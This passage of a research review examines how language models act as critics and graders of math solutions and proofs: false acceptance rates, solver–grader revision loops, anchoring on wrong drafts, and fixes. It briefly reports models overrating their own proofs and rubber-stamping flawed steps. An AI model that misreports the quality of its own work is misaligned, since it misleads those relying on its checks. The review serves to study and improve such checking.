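
The table assumes that flawed solutions end in wrong answers. In the lower right cell, the critic misjudges the solution only if it reaches the same wrong answer as the solver, through the same mistake or by chance. Solving the problem therefore has a large effect on verdicts about correct solutions but little effect when the solution is flawed. It may not help much with locating an error either, since a mismatch between final answers doesn't show which step went wrong.

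The results from Zhou and colleagues fit this account. As problems got easier, critics accepted more of the correct solutions in all three subject areas and all model families, but their success at rejecting flawed solutions showed no consistent trend. This support is indirect, because a problem's difficulty is an average over 15 models and doesn't show whether the critic itself could solve it. Two reasoning models also got better at rejecting flawed solutions when problems were easier. For such models, being able to solve a problem may help in judging both correct and flawed solutions.

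Even if the two skills are strongly linked, a model can still succeed at one and fail at the other on many questions. Lin and colleagues compared results question by question and found that every model correctly judged some answers even though it could neither answer the question itself nor correct the answer it was given. They take this as a sign that models have knowledge they don't express when they answer, but some of it must be luck. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and judges answers by flipping a coin would judge correctly on about half of the other 60%, so it would seem to judge without being able to solve on about 30% of all questions. Larger models had fewer inconsistencies, and some of these were of the opposite kind, in which the model answered the question correctly and corrected the supplied answer but misjudged whether that answer was right.

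A direct test would give a model both a correct and a flawed solution to every problem. It would then compare how well the model critiques solutions to problems it can solve and problems it can't, separately for correct and flawed solutions. It would also have to score whether the model judges a solution's correctness accurately separately from whether it locates the error, since being able to solve a problem may improve one and not the other.

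## Solving and grading mathematical proofs

Researchers usually call a critic of proofs a *grader*. A grader has to judge every inference and notice anything the argument needs but leaves out. It can't check a proof by comparing final answers, because the problem states the conclusion and a wrong proof ends with the same line as a right one.

### What a grader has to notice

Suppose the task is to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n, and someone writes:

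1. n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1), and both factors are even.
2. One of the two factors is divisible by 4.
3. So the product is divisible by 2 × 4 = 8.

Every line is true, but line 2 is stated without a reason. The missing reason is that the factors are consecutive even numbers, and every second even number is a multiple of 4. A lenient grader would accept the line as obvious, while a strict one would ask for the reason. In a research paper, a step left unexplained like this can contain the whole difficulty of the problem.

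*Hard2Verify* describes two incomplete proof steps that Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted as correct. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds for a single input and then treated it as true for all inputs. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left one case out of a proof by cases.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a valid proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs by six models and had 13 experienced olympiad competitors judge them. On problems with a final answer, requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

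Human graders don't always agree, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a model's grading. When two of the judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Agreement is lower on research-level mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), pairs of experts gave the same 0-to-3 grade for overall progress in 56.2% of cases.

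### The same models as provers and graders

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tests how well models solve and grade problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. Human experts scored the models' proofs from 0 to 7. In a separate test, IMO-GradingBench, models were given 1,000 proofs without a reference solution and labelled each one correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four labels were about equally common, so random guesses would be right about 25% of the time.

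| Model | Score on 30 advanced proof problems | Correct label when grading | Average grading error (share of the 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |

The best prover scored more than three times as high as o3 on writing proofs, but when grading them it chose the right label slightly less often than o3 did. Its grades were slightly closer to the human grades on average, so which model grades better depends partly on the measure.

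GPT-5 did about as well as people on the simpler task of judging whether a proof is correct. It matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. GPT-4.1 matched it on 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have got by rejecting every proof.

False acceptance rates also varied widely among 2025 models. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 accepted 6% of flawed solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, Claude Sonnet 4 41% and GPT-4.1 80%. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest of the three models that wrote the solutions, with 4 of its 72 fully correct. The critics had to label every step, and one objection meant the whole solution was rejected, so the rates could be higher if the models gave only an overall verdict.

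In 2026, Kong and colleagues had newer models write proofs for 245 problems from university courses and doctoral exams, and grade 888 proofs that experts had annotated. The table gives percentages for nine of the eleven entries, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
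|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 78.9 | 26.7 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 29.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 66.9 | 35.0 | 66.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0 | 80.8 | 36.9 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 71.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5 | 33.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 91.5 | 44.8 | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2 | 61.3 | 67.0 |

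Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b are almost identical as graders, although Opus proved nearly three times as many problems. The correlation between proving undergraduate problems and rejecting invalid proofs is about 0.6 across all eleven entries and about 0.9 without Opus. But models that reject more invalid proofs also tend to reject more valid ones, so part of this correlation reflects strictness. Balanced accuracy, which accounts for strictness, only ranges from 66% to 76%, and its correlation with proving is about 0.45.

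The false acceptance rates in the table are probably higher than they would be for ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which an automatic verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, and these are likely to be hard to judge. The proving scores also come from an automatic verifier, which makes mistakes.

### Grading one's own proofs

Models often grade their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, o3 correctly graded 76.9% of its own proofs and 85–88% of those by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini showed the same pattern, but Qwen3-235B graded its own proofs more accurately than those of the other models.

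Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained their model to assess itself more honestly. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a set of 300 research-level tasks in theoretical computer science, finds the problem in a newer model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous in 93.4% of cases, so asking again rarely raised any doubt. Critiques by a different model separated correct from incorrect proofs well, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. (AUROC is the probability that a correct proof gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.)

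The reason may be that a model grading a proof misses the same errors it missed when writing it, rather than that it favors familiar writing. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared graders' scores for proofs from their own and other model families, controlling for each proof's quality as judged by human experts. Any preference for the grader's own family was negligible. This conflicts with the favoritism that Lu and colleagues inferred from solutions to other kinds of problems.

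Models can recognize some of these errors in another setting. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) used proofs in a simple logical notation that a program can check. Models often wrote invalid inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation.

### The Cognitive Well

Many systems for difficult proofs combine a solver and a grader in a loop:

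1. The solver writes a proof.
2. The grader, usually another copy of the same model, lists the flaws and gives a score.
3. The solver revises the proof to remove those flaws.
4. The grader and solver repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proof gets full marks, often several times in a row.

Each round of revision removes only the flaws that the grader detects. The loop can therefore end with a consistent, polished proof that is badly wrong, because the grader rates the remaining fatal flaw as minor. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, named this outcome the *Cognitive Well*. They suspect that the revisions cause it by fitting the proof to the grader's objections.

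Huang and Yang's system accepts a proof after five perfect scores in a row. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it returned an accepted proof for 28 of 30 advanced problems, but human experts gave its proofs only 24.8% of the available points.

When Dang and colleagues ran the system themselves, they saw far fewer false acceptances. The system accepted proofs for 15 problems, and an automatic grader with reference solutions gave 14 of them full marks. One likely reason for the difference is that their result comes from a single run. The earlier experiment allowed up to 100 runs per problem and stopped when one produced an accepted proof, so a wrong proof had more chances to get through. The automatic grader may also have missed errors that human experts would catch.

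The researchers found one false acceptance, on a problem that asked for all functions satisfying an equation. The solution included an explicit admission that it had not ruled out one class of functions. The system's grader accepted this solution in 6 of 20 new checks, but in none of 20 after the researchers deleted the admission. The grader seems to have checked whether the partial results were true, not whether they solved the problem. Better instructions might fix that, so this case is only weak evidence that graders miss deep flaws after many revisions.

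At an acceptance rate of 6 in 20, a proof would pass five independent checks in a row about once in 400 tries. Five checks are less safe than they sound, because a loop with up to 30 rounds in each of 100 runs can produce thousands of drafts, and revision favors the drafts that the grader is most likely to accept.

### Testing the doubtful steps separately

Dang and colleagues try to escape the well by taking the doubtful claims out of the proof. When the proofs stop improving, their system does the following:

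1. A model picks out statements that the best proofs depend on.
2. Fresh copies of the solver, which don't see the original proof, try to prove each statement and also its negation.
3. If either attempt succeeds, the system saves the result.
4. New solvers receive the saved results and try the original problem again, except for one solver that starts from nothing.

For the proof about n² − 1, the system might extract the claim that one of two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 4. A fresh solver could prove this and fill the gap. If the claim were instead that both factors are divisible by 4, a fresh solver could disprove it with n = 3, where the factors are 2 and 4. The next solver would have a reason to abandon the approach instead of refining it.

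With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the 30 advanced problems. Without separately testing statements, the system scored 34.3%, even though the researchers let it process up to 2.1 million tokens (pieces of text) per problem, as many as the full system used on its hardest problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system scored 87.6% and cost about $9 per problem.

These scores measure the quality of the final proofs, not how often the grader accepts a wrong one. Testing statements separately also gives the solver useful intermediate results, and some of the gain may come from those results rather than from escaping wells.

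A further experiment used 73 extracted statements to test the effect of hiding the original proof. Solvers settled 30 in isolation and 25 when they also saw the original problem and earlier attempts at it. Dang and colleagues emphasize that 20 of the 30 successes became failures when solvers saw this material. But the total fell by only five, so 15 statements must have changed in the opposite direction. Many of these 20 changes could therefore be ordinary variation between attempts, and a net difference of five is too small to show that hiding the proof helps.

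The system's grader is also deliberately strict. The table compares two graders on IMO-GradingBench, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro and counting a score of 6 or 7 as acceptance:

| Grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader, no reference solution | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Standard grader with reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

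The strict grader does barely better than random labels on the usual benchmark score. But as with verifier gain, strictness can help in a loop, where rejecting a good proof only adds another round. A third version, which was given some of the system's own attempts at each problem, labeled 49.8% of cases correctly, but it accepted more flawed proofs than the strict grader and worked less well in the loop.

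### A critic with a memory and a fresh critic

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger et al., 2026) describes a system for open research problems in which one copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and another critiques each draft. The critic remembers earlier drafts and its comments on them, but the system clears this memory every three rounds. If a critic that remembers earlier drafts accepts the current one, one that hasn't seen them checks it too, and the system returns the proof only if both accept it.

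ProofCouncil took part in a round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the round, which had ten problems whose solutions were not public. Expert referees judged six of ProofCouncil's solutions correct or needing only minor revisions. It submitted nothing for one problem because of technical failures. A single query to GPT-5.5-Pro solved four of the other nine.

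On problem 10, the critic with a memory accepted drafts at seven iterations. Fresh critics rejected all seven, and the referees agreed that the solution was incomplete. This fits the idea that earlier drafts influence a critic's judgment. But it is only one problem, and a fresh critic that rejected everything would have done equally well on it.

The critics also made mistakes. On problem 8, they accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim the cited references did not support. On problem 3, the critic rejected every version, although the referees found the solution correct but in need of minor revisions.

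Schmitt and colleagues investigated the false acceptance by giving GPT-5.5-Pro more information in stages. With only the proof, it partly identified the weak point but underestimated how serious it was and recommended minor revisions. After also seeing a human solution, it found that a substantial part of the proof was missing and recommended major revisions. Given the referees' reports as well, it concluded that the proof had never established the central claim.

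Before First Proof, the team had also collected 30 open problems from researchers, who reviewed 21 of the results. They judged five solutions complete and two promising. They found no false proofs among the results that claimed to solve the stated problem, but two proofs solved an easier version of the problem. A critic is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake if it reads the problem the same way the author did.

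### Whether grading has kept pace

Models now prove major open results. Some of their proofs are written in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every inference, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. But most proofs are still written in ordinary language and need a grader.

Models have improved quickly at writing mathematical proofs. GPT-5.6 Pro wrote correct proofs for 204 of the 300 tasks in *TCS-BENCH*. In First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten research problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

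Grading seems to have improved less than solving, though the comparison is rough. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave models proofs from IMO-GradingBench together with reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision in 84.0% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 85.5%. The error rates of the standard grader above imply about 77% agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dang and colleagues' system scored 55% on advanced proofs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two grading tests used different prompts and samples, and a grader that failed every proof would agree with the human decision in 66% to 72% of cases.

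Grayzel also found that gpt-oss-120b graded about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at a hundredth of the cost. But in a study by Naik and colleagues that Grayzel cites, cheap models did worse than the best ones without reference solutions. Grayzel suggests that graders have less to work out themselves when they have a reference solution, which would make solving ability matter less. Yet in the Open Proof Corpus, reference solutions raised or lowered most models' accuracy by no more than about three points.

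Repeated grading filters out many wrong proofs, but some still get through. In Grayzel's tests, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that three cheap models all passed. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) had a model check each proof eight times. Human experts found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that passed all eight checks, and in 30.2% of those that passed seven. A single objection is therefore a serious warning. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that checks each proof up to 64 times and accepts it only if no check raises an objection.

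Breaking a proof into smaller parts may help more than repeating the same check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested graders on 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. Standard graders based on GPT-5.4 missed the planted flaws and objected to valid proofs. Another system checked each deduction and then tried to confirm any flaw it found. It caught all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones.

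A prover also needs to be able to tell when it has failed. In First Proof's third batch, a wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system based on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems, and that three of its five submissions counted as correct.

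The newest graders that Kong and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models may accept fewer invalid proofs. This is hard to measure on research mathematics because few proofs have reliable human grades. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test from the 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch. Excluding one error-ridden system and every solution on which the referees disagreed left 16 proofs, of which only three were correct.

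## How a presented solution influences the critic

Reading a solution can inform a critic's judgment, but it can also make the critic more likely to repeat the solution's mistakes. This effect is a form of *anchoring*, a bias that psychologists first described in people. When people see a number before making an estimate, their estimate shifts towards that number, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

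Language models have the same bias. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four small models 100 factual questions, each with nine numerical options. A sentence about a slot machine came before each question and contained either a number or, as a control, a string of Xs. For one question, the right answer was 27 days and the slot-machine number was 15 or 49. In all four models, the number made the option that matched it more competitive with the right answer on average.

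A flawed solution can affect a critic in a similar way. With the cyclist's solution, it might go like this:

1. The critic reads the problem and the solution together, so everything it writes can depend on both.
2. Step 3 of the solution treats the average speed as the mean of 15 and 10, and supplies the value 12.5 km/h.
3. The critic adopts this framing, checks that (15 + 10) ÷ 2 is 12.5, and finds no mistake.
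4. It uses 12.5 to check the next step, finds that 75 ÷ 12.5 is 6, and accepts the solution.

The critic confirms the solution's values instead of deriving its own. It never divides the total distance by the total time, which would have given 12 km/h.

A solution, unlike the slot-machine number, is relevant to the question and often right, so a critic shouldn't ignore it. This makes anchoring on solutions harder to remove than anchoring on irrelevant numbers.

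### Similar effects with other causes

A model may also accept a wrong answer out of deference. If a user writes that they are sure the ride takes 6 hours, the model may agree in order to please them, even if they give no reasoning. Anchoring differs from deference in that it can happen even when nobody vouches for the solution.

Lu and colleagues concluded from their comparison of model families that a critic may also favor solutions that resemble its own. This effect depends on the solution's source, whereas a critic can anchor on a solution from any source.

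Finally, a critic may accept a mistake because it would have made the same one without seeing the solution. Researchers can distinguish this from anchoring by having the critic solve the problem with the solution hidden. If it gets the problem right, the solution had misled it, but if it makes the same mistake, anchoring isn't needed to explain the error.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. The answers came from the same six models, and the critics did not know which model had written which. A critic's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how readily each critic accepted answers and how hard each model's errors were to spot. Repeated mistakes, rather than favoritism, could explain much of this difference. When the models answered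 the questions again without seeing the wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases.

### Solving a problem after reading a wrong solution

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how wrong solutions affect models that then solve the problem themselves. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of science and general-knowledge questions, one set of questions about computer code, and the number puzzle Game of 24. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the competition mathematics.

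Each model tried every problem 16 times from scratch, 16 times after reading one wrong draft, and 16 times after reading two. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so they weren't obviously bad. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems for which these models had produced at least two correct and two wrong solutions. The prompt told the model to check the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal mistake and give a verdict. If the draft was wrong, the model had to write a correct solution and could reuse sound ideas from the draft.

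On the competition problems, one wrong draft typically lowered the open models' accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell further, from 51.9% to 17.5% on ten problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition. GPT-5's accuracy on that set fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, a difference of one attempt in 160, but it fell by about six points on two of the other three competition sets.

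Correct drafts helped. GPT-OSS-20B solved 73.1% of the same AIME problems when the draft was right, well above its score without a draft.

Cheng and colleagues also changed the prompt in two ways. In one version, they stated repeatedly that the draft's answer was wrong and told the model not to copy it. In the other, they left out the instruction to check the draft. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the ten AIME problems.

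| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Wrong draft, no instruction to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 57.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 56.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 43.8 |

Labelling the draft as wrong didn't bring any model back to its score without a draft. It raised the Nemotron and Qwen models' scores by 7 to 11 points, didn't help GPT-OSS-20B, and made GPT-OSS-120B much worse.

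The most striking result, GPT-OSS-20B's 34-point loss, shrank to 11 points when the model didn't have to check the draft first (last column). The other three competition sets show a similar pattern. Much of the loss therefore comes from combining a wrong draft with an instruction to check it, perhaps because the model puts its effort into checking and then solves the problem hastily. The instruction made little difference to the Nemotron and Qwen models on these problems. The table covers only ten problems, so small differences mean little.

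On the multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, most models scored higher with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. Nemotron-32B, for instance, scored 80.3% with the labelled draft and 67.2% without one. The label probably helped by ruling out one of the options, so the higher scores don't show that the draft had stopped influencing the models.

### Measuring what carries over from the draft

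In Game of 24, the player combines four whole numbers, using each once, to make 24. Every attempt can be drawn as a tree with the numbers at its tips and the operations at its branching points. *Tree edit distance* is the smallest number of changes that turn one tree into another, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels a tip or branching point.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the wrong draft is (8 + 4) × 3 − 6 = 30. A model that then tries (8 − 4) × 3 + 6 = 18 has made only two changes, swapping the plus and the minus. The correct solution, (8 − 6) × 3 × 4 = 24, is four changes from the draft.

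Cheng and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to the draft when the models had read it than when they had not. This held even when the prompt said that the draft was wrong, and when the team removed the sentence that allowed the models to reuse its ideas. The models were therefore not merely following an instruction to reuse parts of the draft. Being close to the draft isn't a mistake in itself, since a correct solution may be only a few changes away from a wrong one.

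A wrong draft can lower a model's accuracy even when the model correctly rejects it. GPT-OSS-20B solved 28.5% of the AIME problems when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, compared with 51.9% without a draft. Nemotron-32B did better after rejecting the draft (93.3%) than without one (83.8%). Both comparisons favor the draft condition, because a model is more likely to spot a wrong draft in an attempt that is going well, so GPT-OSS-20B's drop is stronger evidence than Nemotron-32B's gain.

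All these scores measure whether a model solves the problem after seeing a wrong solution. They are only indirect evidence about critiquing, because a critic could reject every wrong draft and still get a low score. However, one analysis does bear on verdicts. Cheng and colleagues studied attempts in which a model had rejected the draft, which meant leaving out problems on which it never clearly did so. For Nemotron-32B, this removed only 4 of the 653 Game of 24 puzzles, but 276 of the 569 general-knowledge questions. As in the tests by Lu and colleagues, puzzle answers were easier to check than facts.

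### Critics that read first and critics that solve first

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that when Qwen2.5-72B critiqued solutions to difficult mathematics problems, it often approved wrong steps without engaging with the mathematics. The paper calls this "rubber-stamping" and illustrates it with examples, which can't show whether the critic would have solved the problems correctly on its own.

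In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used Qwen3-4B as the critic. This small open model solves 93% of the test's grade-school problems by itself. It judged wrong answers that it tends to find plausible, so its false acceptance rates are higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes.

A critic prompted to recompute the answer independently and reject the supplied one if in doubt accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the critic had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the supplied one, it accepted only 1.2% of them. The supplied answer remained visible, and the critic's own answer was correct 97% of the time. Hiding the supplied answer until the critic had solved the problem worked equally well, and the critic still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

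Zhou also derives a limit on how many wrong answers an independent critic can accept. Suppose the critic solves the problem without being influenced by the supplied answer and accepts only an exact match. It can accept a wrong answer only if it makes a mistake of its own and arrives at the same answer. Therefore,

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy

where the accuracy is measured on the problems whose supplied answers are wrong. For a critic that solves 93% of them, the limit is 7%. A rate of 71.9% means that the critic didn't solve the problems independently, although the prompt told it to. The supplied answer may have distorted its calculation, or it may have skipped the calculation and judged whether the answer looked right. The limit can't tell these apart.

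In a related experiment with answers by another model, the critic could write up to 2,048 tokens when it solved the problem first, but only 256 when it read the answer first. Some of the benefit of solving first could come from the extra room to reason, not just from the order of the tasks. As with the hardware reviews described earlier, a critic that must answer quickly can look worse than it is.

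### When solving first doesn't help

In the medical study, Jin and colleagues found almost the opposite. Critics accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, even though they judged each one without seeing the conversation that had produced it. Hiding the answer and making the critic solve the question again raised false acceptance from 68–76% to 83–95%, depending on the dataset.

The two studies differ in how well the critic can solve the problems. Qwen3-4B could solve nearly all of the grade-school problems, so its independent answers exposed the wrong solutions. The medical models answered only about 41% of their questions correctly and tended to repeat their mistakes, so a second answer by the same model seems to confirm the first. Zhou found a similar limit with programming problems, where solving first made a very small critic less reliable because most of its own solutions were wrong.

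If a critic solves the problem first and accepts only matching answers, it will reject correct solutions to problems it can't solve itself. The method also needs a final answer to compare, so it doesn't work for proofs or for locating errors.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model first answers without seeing the supplied answer, then identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the two answers. A fresh copy of the model, shown neither answer, looks for this detail in the image. The original model then uses the copy's report to decide which answer the image supports. This lowered average false acceptance to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative they tested. Balanced accuracy rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, so the critics remained poor. Dang and colleagues similarly tested doubtful claims in proofs separately.

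### Giving the critic another starting point

A reference solution gives the critic correct reasoning to start from, even if the critic can't solve the problem itself. This usually helps critics locate errors, though Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse on grade-school problems when it had a reference solution.

Reference solutions aren't available for new problems, so *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* uses them only to produce training examples. The method, called SCRIT, works as follows:

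1. Qwen2.5-72B reads a correct solution and notes the main ideas and likely pitfalls.
2. It critiques another solution step by step until it finds an error, gives a verdict and writes a correction.
3. It checks the correction without the reference solution, and SCRIT discards the critique if the correction fails this check.
4. The model trains on the remaining critiques, without the reference solutions.

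The check in step 3 addresses a problem that the reference solution creates. A critic that has been given the right answer may approve every intermediate step and then reject the last one because the answer doesn't match. About half of the 665,000 critiques passed the check, with pass rates ranging from 91.8% on grade-school problems to 27.1% on olympiad problems. The training data are therefore skewed toward easier problems, where the critic needs the least help.

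A controlled comparison uses two scores to show how much the reference solutions contributed. The first is the share of solutions for which the critic's correction reaches the right answer. The second combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, and requires the critic to locate the first error.

| Training examples | Correction score | Error-location score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.8 |
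| Critiques written without a reference | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Critiques written with a reference | 58.3 | 45.1 |

The model learned little about locating errors from critiques written without a reference solution, possibly because many of them approved wrong steps. It improved noticeably when trained on critiques written with a reference, and after training it could judge new solutions without one. The main drawbacks are that this method requires training and a large collection of problems with known correct solutions.

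### Fresh contexts and warnings

Starting a new context removes earlier drafts and verdicts, but the critic still sees the solution it has to judge. When *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, checks a single step, it shows the critic only that step and the earlier results the step relies on. This is meant to stop the critic from reproducing the solver's reasoning.

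Removing earlier verdicts is worthwhile in itself. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that scores from earlier evaluations make a model a less independent judge. The experiment included low scores assigned at random, so those scores carried no information about the answer. Consistent with this, ProofCouncil's fresh critics rejected drafts that a critic with a memory had accepted. However, Jin and colleagues' results show that a fresh context alone isn't enough.

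Warning a critic is easy, but the results are mixed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning did not reduce the overall influence of earlier scores, though it improved accuracy in one experiment. The paper's own test used documents and an incomplete record about them. Relying on the record made models miss faults that they had caught from the documents alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of four models caught most of these faults again, but they also raised more false alarms.

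### Rewriting the draft or starting over

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a wrong draft before the model used it. In one, the model revises the draft and then solves the problem with the revised version. In the other, it first writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, keeps only the steps of the draft that are correct and fit this strategy, and then solves the problem.

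On the AIME 2024 problems, both methods brought GPT-OSS-20B back to about 53%, slightly above its score without a draft. The fair comparison is with 41.3%, its score when given a draft but no instruction to check it, because the final prompt in both methods also leaves out that instruction. The gain is therefore about 12 points, not the 35 points measured from the original 17.5%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model scored 33.3% with revising and 43.7% with filtering, compared with 47.0% without a draft.

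Both methods at least double the computation. If the aim is only to solve the problem, starting from scratch uses less and often works as well. Cleaning up a draft makes more sense when the draft contains ideas the model wouldn't find by itself. With filtering, Nemotron-32B reached 92.0% on one competition set, compared with 80.4% without a draft.

The team also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over when a draft is wrong. They built 80,000 training examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. Each example reuses the draft's answer if the draft is correct, and otherwise continues with a solution that the model had written without seeing any draft. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this training on four competition sets. The last column averages the two before it, which gives the expected score if half of all drafts are correct.

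| Competition | Wrong draft | Correct draft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 → 40.6 | 73.1 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 45.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 → 20.7 | 73.6 → 49.0 | 46.2 → 34.9 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 → 19.2 | 70.3 → 44.9 | 41.8 → 32.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2 → 27.8 | 76.8 → 49.1 | 49.0 → 38.5 |

The training made the model less vulnerable to wrong drafts but much worse at using correct ones, even though half of the training examples taught it to reuse correct drafts. With equal numbers of correct and wrong drafts, its score would stay the same on AIME 2024 and fall by about 10 points on each of the other sets.

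### Whether longer reasoning reduces anchoring

A common account of anchoring in people is that a fast first judgment relies heavily on the first piece of information. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) applies this account to models. If slower reasoning corrects such judgments, models that reason for longer should anchor less.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models with 12,350 queries about management decisions. Five of the 30 scenarios tested anchoring by adding an irrelevant number to a question that asked for an estimate on a fixed scale. The average answer moved towards that number by 16% of the scale's length, and all seven models showed the effect. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only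 by about a tenth, which could be due to chance.

The models also used far fewer reasoning tokens than the 8,192 Kraishan allowed. GPT-5.1 averaged about 118, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 620, and the other two reasoning models around 1,500. The study therefore can't show what very long reasoning would do.

Earlier findings on anchoring conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models anchored less, one on numerical estimates and one on price negotiations. It also cites a third in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when they wrote a chain of thought or were told to ignore the number.

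These results apply only partly to critics of mathematics, because a critic can refute a wrong solution by calculating, while no derivation could prove the anchor for a management estimate wrong. Longer reasoning gives the critic more opportunity to calculate, and reasoning models are much better at locating errors in ProcessBench. But all the models Cheng and colleagues tested were reasoning models, and most still did worse after reading a wrong draft. How the critic uses the extra reasoning probably matters more than its length. QwQ, for instance, found the error in the cosine problem by testing a specific angle.

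## Arithmetic that is computed inside the model but not used for checking

When a model accepts a wrong answer to a problem it can solve, it may have failed to compute the right answer while checking, or it may have computed it and not used it. The verdict is the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by examining the network's internal activity, mostly in small models doing simple arithmetic.

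### Layers, attention heads and activation patching

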